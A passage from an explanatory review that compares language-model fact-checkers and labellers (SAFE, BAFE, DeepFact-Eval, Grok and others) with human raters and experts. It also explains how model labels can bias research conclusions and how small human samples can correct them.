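The judges are a more serious concern, because they were testing their own system. But a slight bias would not erase SAFE's lead, since the judges would have had to side with it wrongly in 29 of the 76 cases it won. Reviewing disagreements also does not always favour the model. In the study of argument classification, the reviewers found the human label wrong and the model's right in only 10 of 35 disagreements with o3-mini and 13 of 31 with GPT-4o.

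Having reviewers relabel disputed items without seeing the earlier verdicts can reduce the risk of bias. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeepFact* for some of the disagreements between their own fact-checker and existing datasets. On one of those datasets, Factcheck-Bench, the review raised the checker's estimated accuracy from 82% to 93%. But if blinded reviewers follow different rules from the original raters, they will still overturn labels that were correct under the original rules.

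### Who were the human raters?

SAFE's developers wrote that language models "can achieve superhuman rating performance". Gary Marcus, a researcher and frequent critic of claims about AI, objected that "superhuman" might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". VentureBeat quoted him comparing the claim to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. The site agreed that a convincing test would need expert fact-checkers, and asked for details of the raters' qualifications and pay.

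Those details are in the FActScore paper, which is where SAFE's developers got the human labels. Min and colleagues hired freelancers through Upwork, a marketplace for contract work, and paid them $15 to $25 an hour. For the checking, they chose people who listed fact-checking as their expertise, and every worker took a two-hour qualification test. Marcus's description doesn't fit these workers well, because they had more relevant experience than most crowd workers and their pay was similar to the £15 an hour in Hartmann's study, which is high for Prolific.

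His wider point still has some merit, because the freelancers worked quickly. At those rates, $4 per biography paid for 10 to 16 minutes of work, and a biography contained about 34 facts on average. That left 17 to 28 seconds per fact, enough to find a date on a page but rarely enough to compare several sources. Two people checked a tenth of the biographies, and one person checked each of the rest. The 2024 comparison was therefore with individual raters, and a majority vote of three might have done better.

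The Decoder attributes SAFE's advantage partly to people's tendency to rely on memory or subjective judgement. That explanation is unlikely here, since the freelancers were instructed to look up each fact.

### Wikipedia against the whole web

The freelancers had to reject even true facts if English Wikipedia did not support them. One of ChatGPT's biographies correctly stated that Hibo Wardere, a campaigner against female genital mutilation, had published a memoir called *Cut*. Wikipedia did not mention the book, but Google Books listed it. A freelancer who labelled this fact "not supported" followed the instructions. If SAFE found the book and labelled the fact "supported", a judge with full internet access would mark SAFE right and the freelancer wrong.

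To estimate how often this happens, Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 facts labelled "not supported" in ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people, and found support for three. About 27% of all the facts in the study had that label, so if a tenth of those were true, the Wikipedia rule would account for up to 3 points of SAFE's 16-point lead. Because the sample was so small, the real figure could be anywhere from 1 to 7 points.

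The freelancers also followed an unusual rule of labelling a fact "irrelevant" if it depended on an unsupported claim in the same biography. For example, they found no support for the claim that the performer Ylona Garcia had appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, so they labelled "*Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show" irrelevant. That statement is true, and a checker that looked it up could reasonably label it "supported". About 14% of the facts had the label "irrelevant", so even a modest difference in how SAFE applied it could have produced many disagreements.

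Other facts can't be clearly labelled as supported or unsupported. Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has the word "inventor" in its title because he patented a metal detector in 1931, but Alexander Graham Bell had invented one 50 years earlier, so it is debatable whether "Fischer was an inventor" is supported. Min and colleagues reviewed cases in which two freelancers disagreed and found that about 70% were debatable in this way and 21% were plain mistakes. If the disagreements between SAFE and the freelancers included many such cases, some of the 76 wins depended on which reading the judges preferred.

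The freelancers' agreement with each other is further evidence that the rules mattered. The judges found the human label wrong in 81 of the 100 disagreements, which implies that at least 23% of all the human labels were wrong (0.28 × 0.81). When two freelancers checked the same biography, they gave the same label 91% of the time. For both figures to hold, two freelancers would have to give the same wrong label to at least 14% of the facts. Carelessness alone would tend to produce different mistakes. Two freelancers could miss the same evidence, but they would also give the same "wrong" label if they both followed instructions that the judges did not follow.

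Some of SAFE's lead probably came from better searching. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 facts from PerplexityAI's biographies that freelancers had labelled "not supported", and found that three of the labels were wrong. In one case, Wikipedia's page on the newspaper *Românul* confirmed that Zamfir Arbore had worked there, but his own page did not. A search engine can find the newspaper's page as easily as any other, whereas a person with 20 seconds per fact may read only the biography.

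The 2024 study therefore shows that SAFE's labels were closer than the freelancers' to what a researcher would conclude after searching the web. This result is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a chatbot's statements are true, but it doesn't show that SAFE would be more accurate than the freelancers if they had the same evidence.

### People with full internet access

Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer test in 2025 to evaluate BAFE, their checker that tries Wikipedia before Google. Three university students labelled 786 facts from 18 biographies written by Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They could use any source on the internet. They earned $15 an hour, had 40 minutes of training, and practised on 50 examples, which the researchers reviewed with them. A label counted as correct if at least two students chose it.

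| Checker | Evidence | Matched the students' majority |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70.0% |
| SAFE | Google results | 84.5% |
| BAFE | Wikipedia page, then Google results | 89.3% |

These scores are less impressive than they look. The students' chance-corrected agreement of 0.77, together with their other figures, implies that about three-quarters of their labels were the same, presumably "supported". A program that approved every fact without checking would therefore have scored about 76%. FActScore scored lower than that because it relied on a single page, but unlike such a program, it can catch some errors.

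As in the Zurich study, no model could have beaten the people in this test, because the test treated their labels as correct. If two students overlooked a source and rejected a true fact, SAFE would be marked wrong for finding the source and accepting the fact.

In the alternative annotator test, a model can outperform people. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) describes the test with three annotators. The researcher sets one person aside and checks whether that person's label or the model's is closer to the labels of the other two. The researcher repeats this for each person, and the model passes if it outperforms more than half of them. The model judge in that study did better than the people in every case. However, the test still rewards closeness to other people's labels, so it can't reveal a mistake that they all share.

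Zhao and colleagues did not report such a test, but their figures allow a rough version. All three students gave the same label to 685 facts and split two to one on the other 101. Pairs of students agreed on an average of 719 facts, and the third student gave the same label to 685 of those, or 95%.

SAFE matched the majority on 664 facts in total, so it could have matched the other two students on at most 664 of the 719, or 92%. It would have reached that figure only by opposing the majority on every split fact, which is unlikely. If each system sided with the majority on half of the split facts, SAFE's figure would be about 88% and BAFE's about 93%. On average, then, a third student matched the other two more often than SAFE did. BAFE came close to the students' level and may have reached it, but only if it sided with the majority on no more than about a quarter of the split facts.

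This result also has limits. The facts came from only 18 biographies, so a few unusual ones could have changed the scores. BAFE's own developers conducted the test. The students, like the freelancers, were not professional fact-checkers. When the researchers reviewed 50 of the facts the students had disagreed on, they attributed only 24% of the disagreements to mistakes. Most of the others were matters of interpretation, such as whether "City of Men is a TV series" is supported when a film has the same name.

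### How often do human checkers agree?

Chiang and Lee (*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, 2024) hired three Upwork freelancers with fact-checking experience for a harder version of the FActScore task. They asked models for biographies of people who share a name with someone else. One biography combined the birth date of a swimmer named Dick Hanley with the death date of an American football figure of the same name, so it described no real person even though each fact was true of one of the two men. The freelancers had to work out how many people a text seemed to describe, match each one to a Wikipedia page, and check the facts against that page.

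| | Min and colleagues | Chiang and Lee | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Freelancers | Freelancers | Students |
| Evidence | English Wikipedia | Wikipedia pages of people with the same name | The whole internet |
| Number of labels | Three | Three | Two |
| Estimated time per fact | 17 to 28 seconds | 9 to 14 seconds | About 45 seconds |
| Agreement between two people | 88% to 96% | 74% to 85% | About 91% |

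Agreement is given as a range because it varied with the model that wrote the biographies. The students' time is calculated on the assumption that each worked for about ten hours.

SAFE agreed with the FActScore freelancers on 72% of labels, while the freelancers had 91% overall agreement with each other on the same kind of biography under the same rules. SAFE therefore disagreed with the freelancers much more often than they disagreed with each other. The lowest figure in the table is only slightly above 72%, but it is a less fair comparison because Chiang and Lee's task was harder and the figure comes from only ten double-checked biographies.

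SAFE agreed with people more often in the 2025 test, at 84.5%, when both had access to the same kind of evidence. The increase would make sense if the Wikipedia rule had caused many of the earlier disagreements. Other differences could also explain it, because the later test had two labels instead of three, used different biographies and compared SAFE with a majority vote.

### Comparisons with professional fact-checkers

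Biographies suit automatic checkers because most of the facts are names, dates and jobs that someone has already written down. The checkers can do much worse on other material. Huang and colleagues found that SAFE was 55.9% accurate on claims from AI-written research reports.

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), DeVerna and colleagues compared 15 models with the kind of professionals Marcus had in mind. They used political claims that journalists at PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They gave standard models about 12,000 claims and models with web search or extended reasoning about 6,000. Without outside information, the models had F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, averaged over the six ratings. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking,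 but Curated Evidence Can Help*, web search moderately improved the scores of OpenAI's models, but Google's models often failed to find useful sources.

The best setup reached 0.90 after the researchers gave the model summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. Those articles contain the journalists' reasoning about the claims, so the score mostly measures how well a model can recover the journalists' verdicts from their own writing. A model that rated a claim "False" got no credit if PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire", so the lower scores don't show that the models were usually wrong about the facts. Because the journalists' ratings were the reference, here too a model could match the journalists but not beat them.

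## Do experts check difficult claims better than models?

In a 2026 study, doctoral students checked claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. They judged 61% of the test claims correctly when working alone, and 91% after three rounds of reviewing models' verdicts and evidence. The researchers had planted errors in most of the test claims, so these figures may not hold for ordinary claims. Professional fact-checkers often disagree about news claims, which leaves no firm standard for judging a model on them.

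### Hidden test claims in research reports

AI research tools search the web and write long reports that combine findings from many papers. For *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues recruited doctoral students in fields such as public health, education and control theory to check such reports. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area.

Each expert wrote six research questions. Three AI tools wrote reports answering them, and the expert chose one report from each tool to check. The researchers drew about 40 sentences from each report, favouring claims that were central to its argument or that a model had marked as doubtful. The expert then decided whether existing research supported each sentence, marking it unsupported if any detail lacked support.

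The test had 621 claims, including 143 hidden claims whose answers the researchers already knew. They made 120 of these by inserting errors into real sentences. One altered sentence swapped the findings of two papers on antibiotic resistance. Another changed the frequency of resistance genes in soil from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. A third called persistence the primary factor linked to language learners' listening scores, when the original sentence named it as one of several. The other 23 hidden claims were unaltered sentences that made a narrow claim and cited a source that supported it.

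The experts knew that the test contained hidden claims and that they had to do well on them to receive full pay, which averaged about $30 an hour. They still judged only 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). At most 23 of their 56 mistakes could have been rejections of supported claims, so they missed at least 33 of the 120 planted errors.

The experts had much more time than the freelancers in the FActScore study, who spent less than half a minute on each fact. The experts' project took more than 400 hours in total for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim across all rounds. These totals include a second set of claims that the researchers' own annotators checked. But in a pilot, a single hard claim could take hours, and annotators' attention faded as they worked through a long report.

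### Reviewing a model's evidence

The experts first labelled the claims alone. A model then checked the claims and gave its reasons and evidence. Where the model disagreed with the current label, the expert compared the two explanations and either kept the label or changed it. The researchers told the experts that the experts and the model had both made mistakes, but not how accurate the model was. They repeated this process twice with stronger models.

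| Round | Checker whose verdicts the experts reviewed | Experts' accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 60.8% |
| First review | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| Second review | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | About 86% |
| Third review | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

SmolAgents is a general tool for building models that browse the web, and DeepFact-Eval is the researchers' own fact-checker. The researchers also recorded how the experts' verdicts changed. The figures for these changes add up to a final accuracy of 80.4%, so they describe the first review.

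| Expert alone | Model | Expert after review | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |

After reviewing the model's evidence, the experts corrected their answers on 22.4% of the hidden claims and switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 2.8%. The second figure is small partly because the experts were seldom right when the model was wrong. This happened on 23 claims, and the experts switched to the wrong answer on four of them, about one in six.

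On 63 claims, either the expert or the model was right, but not both. After the review, the experts were right on 51 of these (81%). If they had always accepted the model's verdict, they would have been right on 40 (63%), so they were weighing the evidence and not simply deferring to the model. A claim came up for review only when the expert and the model disagreed, so the review couldn't correct mistakes they shared.

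In the table, SmolAgents alone was right on about 73% of the hidden claims, 12 points more than the experts alone. But the test used 15 reports and each expert checked three, which implies only five experts. One or two weak checkers could account for much of the gap.

*CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation, reports a similar benefit from combining people and models. On the newer of its two sets of claims, a model alone was right 71% of the time. People with the model's help were right 74% to 83% of the time, depending on their education, and 77% to 87% when they could also search the web. People who had only the model did better than people who had only web search.

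### What the hidden claims can show

The researchers fixed the answers to the hidden claims in advance, so no model could change them by persuading an expert. The experts' accuracy on these claims rose by 30 points, which would not have happened if they had merely moved towards the models' opinions, right or wrong. The answers also seem sound. About a month after the last review, the researchers showed the experts how each hidden claim had been made, and the experts agreed with 99.3% of the answers.

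However, about 84% of the hidden claims were unsupported, so someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored higher than the experts did after their first review. Reading the models' objections may have made the experts more suspicious in general, which would have raised their scores even if they had become no better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. Only 27% of the claims that the researchers had not altered were unsupported, so the same suspicion would cause many more mistakes in ordinary work.

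Greater suspicion of the claims can't explain all of the experts' improvement. By the end, they were right on 130 of the 143 hidden claims, so they must have accepted at least 10 of the 23 supported claims and caught at least 107 of the 120 planted errors.

The hidden claims also leave out the kind of statement that is hardest to judge. For example, one report called reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, "the most promising approach" to scheduling building projects under changing conditions. The expert read recent surveys of the field and found no consensus. The researchers could not have planted a claim like this because they needed errors they could confirm without being experts themselves, so the experts' accuracy on such claims is unknown.

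The study also had no comparison group that rechecked the claims without a model, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same reports a second, third and fourth time.

### Why search snippets are not enough

Huang and colleagues used the final labels to score automatic fact-checkers on all 621 claims, counting both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported.

| Fact-checker | Base model | Accuracy |
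|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | GPT-4.1 | 52.5% |
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% |

About 60% of the claims were supported, so a program that approved every claim would have scored higher than SAFE. SAFE's main fault was rejecting supported claims. It accepted only 41% of them, while DeepFact-Eval accepted 88% with the same base model.

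Search snippets can often confirm a birth date, but the evidence for a claim in a research report is often spread over several documents. For example, one report stated that exact-match scoring, which is common for short answers, becomes less suitable as answers grow longer. To confirm this, a checker needs papers showing that the method is standard for short answers and others showing that similar methods work poorly for long ones. SAFE tends to reject a claim if no single snippet contains all of it.

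A snippet can also make a false claim look true. Another report stated that positive emotions such as hope and enjoyment had a correlation of 0.798 with students' engagement. That number is in the original study, but it is the correlation for positive and negative emotions combined. A checker that searched for the number would find it and might not read further.

Part of SAFE's low score comes from how the researchers adapted it. SAFE judges atomic facts, and they counted a sentence as unsupported if SAFE rejected any fact in it. If SAFE wrongly rejected 15% of true facts and its mistakes were independent, it would accept only 44% of true sentences containing five facts (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44).

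DeepFact-Eval uses the whole report to interpret a claim, then generates several search queries. A cheaper model summarises the documents it finds. DeepFact-Eval then generates follow-up questions about details the summaries left out, and searches again if there still isn't enough evidence. With GPT-4.1, this costs $1.16 per claim. A version that checks ten related claims together costs 21 cents per claim and was right 76.3% of the time.

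The model still misses errors that a careful reader would find. In one case, it accepted a claim that researchers had trained a special model to evaluate long texts, because a later paper described their work that way. A human checker read the original work and found that the researchers had used existing models as judges.

### Labels revised by the winning model

DeepFact-Eval's scores may be too high because experts used its proposals to revise the labels it was scored against. The experts considered changes proposed by the GPT-4.1 version in the second review and by the GPT-5 version in the third, and the researchers then scored both versions on the revised labels. Whenever an expert accepted a wrong proposal, DeepFact-Eval's mistake became the reference label and counted as a correct answer.

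In the third review, the experts had to recheck 182 of the 621 claims, presumably those on which the GPT-5 version disagreed with the existing label. Its final score of 87.2% means it disagreed with about 79 labels afterwards. Some of that drop is due to the scoring, which no longer distinguished contradicted claims from inconclusive ones. Much of the rest may reflect real corrections, since the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims also rose in that round. But accuracy on the hidden claims doesn't measure how many wrong proposals the experts accepted among the other 478.

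SAFE and VeriScore could not propose changes to the labels, so nobody reviewed any case where SAFE was right and a label was wrong. The researchers had planned to let a rival challenge the labels only if it beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims, and none did. That is good evidence that DeepFact-Eval is the best of these checkers, because no model could revise the answers to those claims, but the size of its lead is less certain.

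The researchers also tested DeepFact-Eval on ExpertQA, an older dataset in which experts had judged sentences from chatbots' answers. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of the 200 labels they sampled. Fourteen of those 90 sentences made no checkable factual claim. The researchers asked experts to relabel 30 of the other 76 without seeing either verdict. These experts agreed with DeepFact-Eval 28 times and with the original label twice. For instance, the original experts had accepted a statement that an in-memory database doesn't save data to disk, although many such databases can.

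This result suggests that experts also make many mistakes outside the *DeepFact* reports. But the experts who relabelled the sentences could use language models as well as search engines, which may have led some of them to the same answers as DeepFact-Eval. They also reviewed only disagreements, so they would have missed any shared errors.

### Main answers and side details

An overall accuracy score weights every claim equally. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured accuracy separately for claims that answer the user's question and for side details. They took 85 questions about misleading information that circulated on Japanese social media, collected answers from eleven language models, and split the answers into 1,913 claims.

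Three professional annotators checked every claim against the same set of up to ten web pages, all from approved sites such as those of government departments, newspapers and companies. Each claim took the three about nine minutes in total and cost $7.50 to check. They recorded whether the pages supported the claim, refuted it or left it unresolved, and whether the claim answered the question or was a side detail. For the question "Is it free to call an ambulance in Japan?", a statement about the price of the call is a main claim, and a statement about hospital fees is a side detail.

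The researchers then gave six models each claim with the text of the page that the annotators had relied on.

| Model | Accuracy on main claims | Accuracy on side details |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 56.3% | 68.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 69.7% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 74.7% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 71.0% | 74.6% |

All six models did worse on main claims than on side details, although the difference was statistically significant only for the first three in the table. Side details outnumbered main claims by about 2.5 to 1, so an overall score mostly reflects the less important claims. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.6%, but three other models did better on main claims.

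The two groups had nearly the same mix of supported, refuted and open claims, so the mix does not explain the gap. The gap may exist because a main claim usually concerns the rumour itself, which official pages may not address directly. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The study also does not show that people check main claims better than models do, because the models were scored against the annotators' labels. The closest thing to a human score comes from two other annotators, who relabelled 50 claims after seeing the passage behind the original verdict. Both matched the final label on 94% of these claims. Given the same kind of passage, the best model had an average F1 score of 0.78 across the three labels. Agreement and F1 are different measures and 50 claims is a small sample, but the gap is large enough to suggest that trained people apply these rules more reliably than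 the six models.

The rule for combining the three labels also calls for some caution, because one person's misreading could decide the result. If one annotator labelled a claim "supported" and the other two thought the pages left it open, the final label was "supported". This makes sense when one person finds a passage that the others missed.

Extra context also easily changed the four open models' labels. Given only the claim and the key passage, LLM-jp-4 labelled 54% of claims as supported. Given the date, the question and the full answer as well, it labelled 93% as supported, despite an instruction to judge the claim alone. The labels from GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 changed much less. The four open models have only 8 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may be less affected.

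### News claims and professional fact-checkers

Comparisons with professionals often use a single organisation's verdict as the correct answer, as *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* did with PolitiFact's ratings. Models in that study scored higher when given article summaries, but each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model only had to find the right summary and copy the rating.

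Professional fact-checkers also disagree with one another, which a single set of verdicts doesn't show. Users of the social network X can ask Grok or Perplexity, two AI chatbots, whether a post is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied nearly 1.7 million such requests from February to September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers' ratings matched one another 64.0% of the time.

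Both chatbots were significantly below the human figure, but a version of Grok that the researchers ran directly, outside X, did not differ significantly from the human figure. *@Grok Is This True?* also reports that the two chatbots agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6% of those posts, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false.

Specialists with fact-checking experience also disagreed often when they judged chatbots' answers to questions about politics and current events. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), they labelled about 300 claims as true or false, and their agreement was low (alpha = 0.39). Most disagreements were about how strictly to read a claim. For example, one claim stated that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and reasonable people can differ on how much evidence "most"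 requires. More senior experts settled these cases.

The AI judge in this study used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and could search the web. Its F1 score against the final labels, averaged over "true" and "false", was 0.69, and it was right on about 74% of the claims. A judge that approved every claim would have been right on 80%, because the researchers had set the share of false claims at 20%, but it would have caught no errors. The AI judge's main fault was calling too many true claims false.

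Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had called false and the specialists had called true. They found that in 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. But the specialists' instructions were to label ambiguous claims "true", so the AI judge was wrong to reject those claims and the 60% overstates how often it was right. Wilde and colleagues do not say in how many cases the specialists were clearly wrong.

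Volunteers also check posts on X by writing short notes that other users rate. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built a system that wrote 1,614 notes over three months, and compared them with 1,332 notes by people on the same posts. The study used 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically moderate raters gave the human notes about 0.79 and the AI notes about 0.10 more. The difference was smaller among raters with stronger political leanings.

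Raters found 13% of the AI notes helpful enough for X to show publicly, compared with 18% of the human notes. This may be because the AI notes usually appeared later and received fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes again scored slightly higher. Raters said the AI notes had more neutral language and better sources, but a note with both can still be wrong, and the study did not measure accuracy.

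## How much human checking do model labels need in research?

A researcher often needs only a few hundred human labels on randomly chosen texts to correct a model's estimate of a single percentage, such as the share of tweets that are hostile. Comparing groups takes more labels, because the researcher has to correct the figure for each group. Without human labels, a model that is right 90% of the time can still lead to a false conclusion. In a large test from 2025, labels from even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about three times in ten. The standard corrections also rely on every text having one right label. Where careful readers disagree, a researcher may be able to report only a range.

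### How accurate labels can mislead

Suppose a political scientist compares 1,000 tweets from each of two parties to see which party is more hostile, and 30% of each party's tweets are hostile. A model labels 90% of each party's tweets correctly, but its errors overstate Party A's hostility and understate Party B's. It labels 100 of Party A's blunt but civil tweets as hostile and misses 100 sarcastic attacks from Party B.

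| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly hostile | 300 | 300 |
| Civil tweets labelled hostile | 100 | 0 |
| Hostile tweets missed | 0 | 100 |
| Total labelled hostile | 400 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The labels show a 20-point difference when the true difference is zero. The usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 16 to 24 points, which looks like strong evidence. Labelling more tweets would narrow the interval but would not correct the error.

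Mistakes unrelated to party can instead make a real difference between the parties harder to detect. If the true shares were 40% and 20%, and the model mislabelled a random tenth of all tweets, the measured shares would be 42% and 26%. The difference would shrink from 20 points to 16, and in a small dataset the researcher might miss it.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, point out that researchers can use model labels directly only if the errors average to zero within every group they compare, which is rare. In their simulation, labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. That figure depends on how they built the simulation, but social scientists often study effects small enough for modest errors to matter.

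### Wrong conclusions in 37 labelling tasks

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens with real texts. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including those of the Zurich study, and collected 13 million labels from 18 models. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that British Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones.

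The researchers tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted a false positive when only the model labels gave a statistically significant difference, and a missed effect when only the human labels did. If both differences were significant but in opposite directions, they counted the result as reversed.

| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall error |
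|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall error gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. By this measure, the smallest Llama model was barely better than random labels. GPT-4o missed or reversed far fewer effects, but it had as many false positives.

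Highly accurate labels could still lead to wrong conclusions. In one task, some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 did so half the time. On several tasks, model labels led to more wrong conclusions than random mistakes would have at the same F1 score, which suggests that the models' errors were often correlated with the groups being compared. Even when GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a significant difference, the estimated size was within 10% of the estimate from human labels in only 2.7% of cases.

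The hypotheses may make the models look worse than they would in ordinary research. Fewer than half grouped the texts by information such as an author's party or gender, and the rest split them by keyword, by length or at random. A keyword such as "Trump" may influence a model's label as well as define the group, so the model's errors are more likely to differ between the groups being compared.

The scoring also depends on a sharp cutoff for statistical significance. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the model's result counts as a false positive, although the two results are nearly the same. When Baumann and colleagues compared the estimates directly, they found no significant difference between the human and model results in 34% to 42% of the cases they had counted as wrong. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may have lower error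 rates.

A researcher could also exploit these differences between models on purpose. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. That figure covers all 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, so it does not show that rewording a single model's prompt a few times would be enough. With only the seven best models, it was 70%. A researcher who tries several prompts and stops when the results look sensible may do something similar by accident. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the model and prompt before the analysis and reporting every combination tried.

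### What 100 human labels can do

With 100 human labels and no model labels, the researchers got false positives in about 10% of cases. When they combined human labels with uncorrected model labels, the rate was 30% to 40%. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall error fell to about 20%, which was lower on average than for any method that used a model.

Labels that rarely lead to a positive finding also produce few false positives. Random labels had a false positive rate of only 8%, but they missed 93% of the real effects. Small human samples also miss real effects, though less often. If 50% of one party's tweets are hostile and 30% of the other's, a researcher with 50 labels from each party would detect the difference only about half the time. With 500 from each, she would almost never miss it, and she would detect a difference between 40% and 30% about nine times in ten.

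The test also favoured the human labels. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators had disagreed, as Gilardi and colleagues had done, and treated the remaining labels as free of error. They drew the sample of 100 from these labels, so the sample could differ from the full set by chance but could not contain a wrong label. A new team of annotators would not match the reference labels perfectly. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, pairs of doctoral students agreed on an average of 53% to 99% of texts, depending on the task. People's mistakes can also differ systematically between the groups being compared. For example, annotators who can see a politician's party may be quicker to call one side's tweets hostile.

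Some of the "wrong" conclusions in the 2025 test may have been right, since a mismatch is not always the model's mistake, as Nakamura and colleagues argue. But the choice of model and prompt would still be a problem. For most hypotheses, some combinations gave a significant difference and others did not, and both conclusions cannot be correct, whatever reference labels are used.

The filter also weakens the study's finding that models were no safer on tasks where people agreed more. Only five of the tasks with a known alpha had a value below 1, largely because the researchers had removed the disputed texts. The remaining data could hardly show whether human agreement matters.

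### Correcting a percentage

Researchers can combine a large set of model labels with a small set of human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method, which for a percentage works like this:

corrected share = model's share in all texts − (model's share in the sample − people's share in the sample)

Suppose a model marks 30% of 10,000 texts as positive. On a separate random sample of 500 texts from the same collection, it marks 31% and people mark 26%. The model's figure is five points too high on the sample, so subtracting five points from 30% gives a corrected estimate of 25%.

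The estimate has two sources of uncertainty: the model's average error, which comes from only 500 texts, and the model's share, which comes from 10,000. The 95% confidence interval is

corrected share ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors ÷ 500 + variance of the model's labels ÷ 10,000)

If the model and the people disagreed on 35 of the 500 texts, the three possible estimates would be:

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
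|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 30% | ± 0.9 points |
| Human labels alone | 26% | ± 3.8 points |
| Corrected estimate | 25% | ± 2.4 points |

The model alone appears the most precise because its margin of error doesn't account for its labelling mistakes. Without the model, people would have to label about 1,230 texts instead of 500 to reach a margin of 2.4 points.

The formula also shows how many texts people must check for a given margin of error. The figures in the table hold if the model has labelled a very large collection, its false alarms and misses balance, and people would mark 26% of the texts positive.

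| How often model and people disagree | ± 5 points | ± 3 points | ± 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of texts | 80 | 210 | 480 |
| 10% of texts | 150 | 430 | 960 |
| 20% of texts | 310 | 850 | 1,920 |
| Human labels alone | 300 | 820 | 1,850 |

Comparing two groups with the same precision takes about twice as many human labels in each group, or four times as many overall.

When the model and people disagree on 20% of the texts, the correction needs slightly more human labels than using no model at all. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the model's labels a weight, λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version of the formula that amounts to

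corrected share = people's share in the sample + λ × (model's share in all texts − model's share in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. In the example, λ = 0.5 would give 25.5%. The method uses a lower λ when the model's labels predict the human labels poorly, so in large samples its estimates are almost never less precise than estimates from human labels alone.

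The idea comes from survey research, where statisticians have long used a small sample of careful measurements to correct easily obtained predictions. The sample must be random here too. If people check only the texts that seem easy, the model's errors on those texts may be a poor guide to its errors on the rest. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, also warn against using the same data to train a model and to correct it, because this makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Researchers risk a similar problem if they pick the prompt that does best on 500 human labels and then use the same 500 to estimate its errors.

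### Correcting a comparison between groups

Design-based supervised learning, the method that Egami and colleagues developed, applies the same kind of correction to a regression. First, a statistical model learns from the human-labelled texts how to predict the human label from the language model's label and other information. The prediction for each text comes from a version that did not learn from that text. The researcher then calculates a corrected value for every text that people have checked:

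corrected value = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) ÷ chance of being checked

Unchecked texts keep their predicted labels, and the researcher runs the usual regression on the resulting values.

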